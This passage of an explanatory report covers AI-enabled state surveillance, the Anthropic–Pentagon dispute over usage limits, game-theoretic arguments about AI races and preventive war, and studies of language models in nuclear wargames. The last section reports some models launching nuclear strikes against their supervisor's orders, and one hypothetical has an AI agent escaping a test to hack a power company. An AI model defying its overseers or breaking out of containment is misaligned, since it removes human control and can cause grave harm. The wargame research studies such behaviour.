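3. Police and other agencies find new uses for it.
4. Courts, regulators and parliament do little to check those uses.
5. The government turns it on protesters, journalists or rival politicians.

Facial recognition on the Moscow metro followed a similar sequence, though Russia was already an autocracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the authorities introduced a system called Sfera as a modern way to pay fares. It drew on passport records and data from public services. By the time a 2022 law on biometric data exempted the police and intelligence services from its restrictions, police had used Sfera to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, when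 no protest had begun.

Parts of the same process have occurred elsewhere. Privacy International's *When Spiders Share Webs* reports that the EU has paid for a police database in West Africa, and that documents released to campaigners show one of its purposes was to curb free movement within the region. In Latin America, Chatham House (2022) found that governments had bought facial recognition through opaque procurement and were using it on weak legal grounds.

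A country can stop at any of these steps. The journalist Ball (2026) points out in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that London has had cameras everywhere for years and life there has barely changed. One reason is that hardly anyone watches the footage, an accidental protection that AI could remove.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues asked which features of an AI system help a government act in authoritarian ways, and whether those features differ between democracies and dictatorships. They chose six systems that used machine learning or similar techniques for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. The systems had to come from different kinds of political regime, and each needed enough public information in English to be studied.

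| System | Country | What it does | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in the street | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flags welfare applications for possible fraud | Amsterdam scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifies suspected militants in Gaza as targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
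| IJOP | China | Combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some to police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces on the Moscow metro | Expanding |

The researchers found many of the same features in democracies and dictatorships, though they had expected them to vary greatly between types of regime. The shared features included linked databases, civilian systems that police had taken over, gaps in the law, and staff who ignored the rules or trusted the software too much. For example, Israel's army said analysts checked Lavender's targets, but investigative journalists reported that some spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male.

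Surveillance systems have not always required very advanced AI. The one in Xinjiang used sophisticated software to collect information but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain.

The study is better at showing how abuse can happen than how often it does. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that prevent them for later research. They also chose systems from categories that already worried researchers, so their sample can't show how common abuse is across systems in general.

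Six cases are also too few to show that the type of regime makes little difference. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, sees a possible difference between regimes in the findings. The Chinese and Russian systems helped the authorities control information and act before people protested, while the American and Israeli systems had safeguards that did little in practice. This difference matters because courts or voters can sometimes strengthen a weak safeguard.

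### Poland, Brazil and American student visas

Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) collects cases from many more countries, including democracies. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and looked specifically for abuses, so its cases cannot show how common abuses are. Some of the tools in the report work without AI.

One of those tools is spyware, and the report's cases include Poland. In 2017 the country's anti-corruption agency used money from a fund for crime victims to buy Pegasus, Israeli software that can take over a phone. In 2019 someone used Pegasus to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign. The Canadian research group Citizen Lab counted 33 intrusions in about six months. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages, and the ruling party won the election.

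That party lost power in 2023. The new prosecutor general reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, some of whom may have been ordinary criminal suspects. Poland's government had used a tool for fighting crime to spy on a leading opponent, but the spying did not keep it in office.

The report's example from Brazil is facial recognition. Since 2019, 90% of the people arrested there with its help have been Black, according to a monitoring project that Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, cites. Black and mixed-race people make up about 56% of the population. The gap could come from errors in the software, from where police put the cameras, or from whom they were already looking for. Discrimination like this is a serious harm, but it differs from using the cameras to keep a party in power.

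A third case is the United States, where the State Department examines the social media accounts of people applying for student visas, according to EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*. Governments commonly check foreigners more strictly than their own citizens. But a student who wants to keep a visa may decide not to criticise the government or join a protest, even if officials punish few students. Amnesty International (2026) cites its earlier warning that software from the American companies Palantir and Babel Street threatened migrants and pro-Palestinian student protesters.

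### Immigration enforcement and data for sale

Migrants are often among the first to face new surveillance tools. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) describes governments using GPS tags, facial recognition, social media monitoring and AI on migrants. In April 2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help the agency choose whom to deport and to track their cases.

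Enforcing immigration law is a normal job for an elected government. The concern is that a system for finding migrants also collects information about citizens, which agencies may later use for something else. Flock's number-plate cameras show how this could happen without any central plan. They operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws that limit access to number-plate data.

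Police have to record a reason for each search, but often enter one too vague to audit. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. No single organisation is clearly responsible for preventing misuse of the camera network, so it is harder to control than a system with one owner.

Federal agencies can also buy personal data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of someone's past movements from a phone company. Agencies have still argued that they can buy similar records from data brokers without one.

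These purchases matter more now that AI can analyse the data. When Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2013, the agency had more data than it could make sense of. According to Ball, it could point to only one success, detecting an $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. He argues that policy and budgets, rather than technology, now limit surveillance in the United States. He also describes federal agents using AI to infiltrate a protest movement, but as a hypothetical.

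### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over these limits became public. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

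In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that some domestic mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

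On 26 February, the day Anthropic published that statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on social media that the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. He wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes but did not explain what those included, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said no further restriction was necessary because the law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance.

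The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, but they disagreed about whether existing law was enough to prevent it. Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of ten million people and asks an AI model to find everyone who attended a protest. A contract for "all lawful uses" might permit this, while Anthropic's terms appear to forbid it. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned any such surveillance.

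The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Anthropic's product. The Pentagon's case has some force, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and an army needs to know that its equipment will be available. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes, which a private company can normally do.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Hours later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

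Each side has won a court ruling. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon had enough reason to see Claude as a security risk.

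Lin did not decide what surveillance the law should allow, and had written earlier in the case that this was not a question for her court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should decide. MeriTalk reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to watch US citizens.

Legislation would probably do more to limit AI surveillance than a company's terms of use. Lin's order describes Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it might never learn that someone had broken the agreement. It also cannot alter or switch off a model the Pentagon has already installed.

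### Do imports change a country's direction?

Buying surveillance technology could push a country towards autocracy, but a government already moving that way also has more reason to buy it. The most relevant evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*. The paper examines which countries import AI from China and when.

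One study found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI. They were not more likely to buy AI from the United States or other advanced technology from China, so the pattern does not simply reflect a general preference for Chinese goods. These governments were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

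As with police purchases inside China, the timing of imports does not establish cause and effect. Imports may help a government weaken democracy, or fear may lead a government both to pressure the courts and to buy cameras.

AI surveillance is also common in countries that have remained democratic, so having it does not by itself make a country autocratic. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found it in 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. Advanced democracies are generally richer and can afford more of it.

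Ecuador became more democratic after buying a Chinese surveillance system. In 2011, under President Rafael Correa, it began installing thousands of cameras to deal with crime and emergencies. A *New York Times* investigation later found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing Correa's opponents. Correa left office in 2017. His successor closed the agency, but the cameras stayed in place. V-Dem later counted Ecuador among the democracies that had recovered from a period of authoritarian drift.

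The evidence that elected governments buy AI surveillance technology when they are already becoming more authoritarian is stronger than the evidence that the technology causes this shift. It may still help them take the shift further, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Systems that courts, officials and crowds have stopped

Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to find possible fraud in welfare applications. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch or had non-Western nationalities. The city ran bias audits and a pilot. Officials then scrapped the system, citing evidence that it performed worse than the existing process. They could do this fairly easily because they had tested the system before relying on it and had that process to compare it with.

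In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch national system called SyRI, which linked records from many government agencies to look for benefit and tax fraud. The court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

Unlike many of the countries that worry Carrozza and colleagues, the Netherlands has independent courts and a free press. These checks were weaker in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose government banned Pride marches in 2025 and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Participants risked a fine and organisers up to a year in prison, according to CIVICUS Lens. More than 100,000 people still marched through Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish participants.

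## Whether competition over advanced AI leads to war

Fearon's commitment problem can lead a government to fight now rather than trust the promises of a rival that is growing stronger. The standard mathematical version comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call his 2006 work the canonical example of how a shift in power can cause war even when neither side has any secrets.

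Some writers fear that AI could cause the same problem between the United States and China. They mostly mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which could do it far better. If the first country to build either could dominate the rest, its rivals might attack before it succeeded.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B dispute a province that is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A would win a war this year with probability *q*. B is about to acquire a powerful technology, so A's probability of winning would fall to *r* next year. A war in either year would do *c* of damage to each side, and the winner would keep the province.

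If A fights now, it has a chance *q* of getting the province for both years, and it loses *c* in the war whether or not it wins. Fighting now is worth 2*q* − *c* on average.

If A waits, the most B can offer this year is the whole province, worth 1. Next year B will be stronger and will offer A only *r* − *c*, just enough to stop it from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *r* − *c* to A.

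A fights now if 2*q* − *c* is greater than 1 + *r* − *c*. The cost of war is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

2*q* − 1 > *r*

If *q* is 0.8, the left side is 0.6, so A will attack when its chance of winning next year will fall below 60%, even if B offers it the whole province today.

Both countries would prefer a deal to war. Suppose *r* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. War gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 0.3. If B handed over the whole province this year and 60% of it next year, A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4. But next year B will be able to keep the peace by giving A only 20%, so A has no reason to believe that B will hand over 60%.

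So far, winning a war has solved A's problem for good. In reality B might rebuild. Let *d* be the chance that B recovers by next year even though A won, so that A's odds fall to *r* anyway. A now attacks only if:

*q* × [2 − *d* × (1 − *r* + *c*)] > 1 + *r*

The table shows the results when *q* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.1:

| A's chance of winning next year (*r*) | Most A can get by waiting | What A gets by fighting, if victory is permanent | A still attacks if the chance of mere delay is below |
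|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Never attacks |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 63% |

The example covers only two years, which makes A less willing to attack than it would be over a longer period. If the province is worth 1 a year for *n* years and the odds change once, after the first year, A attacks when *nq* − 1 is greater than (*n* − 1)*r*. With two years at stake, a country with an even chance of winning never attacks, however weak it expects to become. With ten years at stake, it attacks if it expects its odds to fall below 44%. A lead that might last for decades is therefore much more dangerous than a brief one.

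The speed of the shift in power also matters. B can compensate A a little each year if it gains strength slowly, but if the whole shift happens within a few months, B may have nothing large enough to offer in time.

### Why AI might fit the example

AI could shift power unusually fast. Like Amodei, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could become a large one once AI does the research that produces better AI.

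In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 navies would have sensors that nobody had expected to see for generations, and missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict when it might happen.

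AI also adds to the other cause of war that Fearon identified, hidden information. A satellite can photograph missiles and measure a data centre, but it cannot show what the models inside can do. Even a company's tests of its own AI are often unreliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers, so both could expect to win.

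*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments that are racing neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to find out the truth.

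Leaders could also start a war because they wrongly believe that advanced AI can give a country a decisive lead. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how soon it arrives. An exercise at the American research organisation RAND gives some support to this. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a big advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, though, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their choices.

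### RAND's study of preventive attack

RAND researchers have also studied whether a government would attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and reaches the same conclusion.

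Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four main variables in his newsletter, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*. Each has a rough counterpart in the worked example:

- The character of the expected shift in power, such as its size and speed. This sets *r*, and how long the shift lasts sets *n*.
- How well an attack would work, which depends on *q* and *d*.
- What an attack would cost, or *c*.
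- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The example assumes that B will exploit its new strength as far as it can, and a government that expected better treatment would have less reason to fight.

The risk of war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, governments that are behind can expect to catch up.

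Burdette and Demelash also find that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The worked example suggests a reason. A country that already had AGI might have a 95% chance of winning now and a 50% chance once its rival had AGI too. It would attack, because 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5. A country with an even chance of winning now would need a much longer time horizon for an attack to make sense. The leader would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a country that was behind would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to attack.

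A large American lead over China in advanced AI might make an attack by China less likely to succeed, but it could also give the United States a reason to attack in order to stay ahead. This weakens the argument, made by some Americans, that such a lead would make the world safer.

### Could the stronger country promise restraint?

The simplest solution would be for the leading country to promise not to use AI to end its rivals' independence, and for the rivals to believe it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable, and they see two main difficulties.

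One problem with promising restraint is that the promise has to hold after advanced AI has changed the balance of power. A president who publicly promises restraint would be embarrassed to break the promise, but that may not deter them if they have a chance to dominate the world. American voters might not even object if breaking a promise to an adversary seemed to benefit them. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country with overwhelming power might not need their cooperation.

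The other difficulty is that governments change. A president may promise restraint sincerely and lose the next election, or may become more ambitious as world domination starts to look possible.

Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make an attack difficult or impossible, not just embarrassing. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI models follow. This could help if foreign governments could check the rules and the US government could not secretly retrain the models.

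Partial trust may be enough to prevent war. In the worked example, with *r* at 0.3, suppose B promises A 60% of the province next year. If B breaks the promise, A gets only 0.2. A will still wait if it is at least 75% confident that B will keep its word. Patell and Guest add that real governments would probably be unsure whether AI could bring a decisive lead, whether the United States was about to get one, and whether it would abuse that lead. Each doubt makes war less attractive, so the United States might not have to offer much reassurance.

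### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal relies on threats instead of promises. It comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* they call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises the idea before criticising it. It works like this:

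1. Governments watch each other's AI projects.
2. If one of them tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project.
3. The sabotage could begin with secret operations that spoil the training of a model and go as far as physical attacks on AI infrastructure.
4. Every government knows this would happen, so none of them tries.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the United States and China are already in roughly this position. They combine MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive. They also see sabotage as protection against a government losing control of its own AI.

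If the threat worked, it would remove the reason for preventive war. B would stop before it gained a decisive lead, so A's odds would never fall far and nobody would have to carry out a major attack.

Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A supporter of MAIM could answer that a saboteur needs to spoil only the most important training run. But the developers could start again, probably with better security, so the sabotage would often only delay them.

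A government would also struggle to decide when to attack a rival's AI project. Progress towards superintelligence will probably consist of many small steps, and outsiders will have poor information about them. A government that acted too early could start a war over an ordinary AI project. If it acted too late, the rival's new AI might be able to stop the attack. Mazarr and two colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

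Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

In a reply to critics quoted by Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This is the commitment problem again, and a good reason to doubt that pledges alone would keep the peace. Patell and Guest respond that Hendrycks and Khoja have not considered whether a country could deliberately earn that trust. Even if promises are unreliable, it doesn't follow that sabotage would work.

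Mazarr's alternative combines mutual pledges not to attack AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A country could spread its computing across many protected sites and keep spare capacity. In the worked example, this raises the chance that an attack would cause only a delay, which makes attacking less attractive.

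Protecting data centres is hard to combine with MAIM, because sabotage can deter a race only while data centres are vulnerable, and a country with well-protected ones can race more safely. The choice depends on whether the greater danger seems to be that one country will get superintelligence and dominate the others, which is a reason to keep data centres vulnerable, or that an ambiguous intelligence report will lead to war, which is a reason to protect them.

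The two countries might also find reasons to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and adds dangers to everyone, such as misuse of AI or AI that does not do what its makers want. These dangers could make it worthwhile for rivals to work together to stop the technology from spreading.

### Why governments might not attack

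Mueller points out that an AI race can cause a war only if a leader wants to use force and then decides that attacking is a good idea despite the risks. Arguments about AI and war tend to focus on the leader's motive. Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments find it hard to decide to attack a rival's programme. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and no rival bombed their programmes before they succeeded. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments have sometimes attacked nuclear sites in weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq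 in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by expanding its secret weapons programme, so even a successful raid may not end the threat.

Governments knew what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas the power of AGI is still a forecast. Those that hesitated to attack a bomb programme should therefore be even more reluctant to attack a data centre. But leaders might take greater risks if they thought AGI would allow a rival to conquer other nuclear powers, which a rival's first bombs did not usually allow.

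Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Power may also shift more slowly than AI progresses. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Fearon makes the same point about drone swarms in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if an AI designed a brilliant swarm, people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of details. Hacking is an important exception because software needs no factory. Fearon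 accepts that if only one side had AI hacking, it could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a short time.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The worked example assumed that A's losses from fighting were fairly small. If *q* is 0.8 and those losses exceed 0.6, A will never attack a rival that offers it the whole province this year, because it does better by accepting, even if it gets nothing next year. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any province, so the question is whether AI could let a country fight a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation.

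Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion by much richer countries. AI could make the United States or China enormously wealthy without removing that protection. To escape retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence.

A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its control systems off computer networks. A footnote mentions the idea of hiding missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not follow. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a country from smuggling in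 its bombs.

Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he considers such AI fanciful. Amodei is less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues say that people guessing what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but a leader planning a nuclear attack would need to be nearly certain that it would work. An untested plan from a superintelligence might not make a leader that certain, however good it was.

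Deterrence is less reassuring in a crisis. If AI made a successful first strike even slightly more plausible, each side might fear that the other was about to try one. Fearon considers this scenario more likely than a planned attack. AI advice could also affect how leaders behave under that pressure.

Nuclear weapons also do much less to protect countries that do not have them. Fearon says AI could improve missile targeting and help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race makes the island more valuable to both sides. Rendall and colleagues expect the race to increase the chance that a crisis there would turn into war. A major war seems more likely to start over Taiwan than with an attack on data centres, because China and the United States already have a serious dispute over the island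 and have prepared to fight over it.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. Comparing the two sites suggests that China is well behind in computing power, but does not measure the gap between the countries.

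This gap could raise or lower the risk of war. It gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear a lasting American lead, and a few giant data centres are easier to attack than many small ones. But if China cannot catch up quickly, the United States has less reason to attack to protect its lead. The gap would matter most if Chinese leaders believed that computing power would soon decide who was dominant.

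Neither government seems to expect that moment soon. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. This is a reason to expect peace, since a government that does not expect a sudden defeat has little reason to start a war to prevent one.

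American rhetoric, however, encourages the belief in a winner-takes-all race that RAND's researchers consider most dangerous. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 an official commission had recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to get AGI first. Politicians often exaggerate, and neither statement calls for an attack, but both could encourage the same belief among Chinese leaders.

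After a summit in September, the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could reduce the risk of war by helping each side tell an accident from an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could quickly explain what had happened, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

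Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

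A rule requiring human involvement could make an accidental war less likely if both armed forces followed it, though each would struggle to check the other's systems. The rule would not solve the commitment problem, because a government can keep humans in charge of every military decision and still use a decisive lead against its rival. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit what either could do after pulling far ahead.

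## Whether AI makes leaders quicker to fight and escalate

A rule that keeps humans involved in military decisions still lets AI advise them, and armed forces already use AI this way. The US military used Claude in its January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The military can also use Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in classified systems. AI could make leaders quicker to fight by giving them bad advice. Autonomous weapons might also start a clash before anyone could stop it, and an army of machines would let a leader go to war without risking many soldiers.

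### Nuclear wargames between AI models

The best-known evidence on advice comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model led a fictional nuclear power in a crisis. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

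In the result that made the news, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use on the battlefield. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), repeats this figure but also describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common" than making nuclear threats.

Both statements come from Payne's paper, which counts in two ways. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or an option above it. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at using nuclear weapons. The rates for individual models are lower, because one side could cross the threshold when the other did not:

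| Model | Games in which it at least hinted at nuclear use | Games in which it chose limited nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% |

Even these figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Two of the options ranked above limited use are threats to destroy cities, which a side could make without firing anything. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so fewer than 20 games may have involved actual use.

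All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme options. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents happened 46 times and always made things worse.

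Payne's summary of his deterrence finding also differs from his paper. In the summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he writes that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, the 25% covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including warnings. For limited nuclear use and above, the main text gives 18%, while an appendix gives four cases out of 28, or 14%. By any of these figures, opponents usually did not de-escalate.

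No model surrendered or made even a symbolic concession. The mildest option any of them chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their moves.

### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but neither side lost points for dead civilians. The scenarios also gave players reasons not to back down. In one, allies would defect from a leader who looked weak. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

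GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, launched one, and won. A model that uses nuclear weapons to win may be following the rules it was given rather than showing a preference for using them.

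League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. The crisis did not turn into war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they regard their explanation as a hypothesis.

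In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Models learn about nuclear strategy from books about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate a country's readiness to use its weapons in order to deter enemies. Officials' private doubts rarely become public, so they seldom appear in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could be given the goal of winning and also have learned from its training data that countries win by making threats.

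Models escalated in wargames well before Payne's study. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). But nuclear use was rare, and peaceful actions were more common than escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

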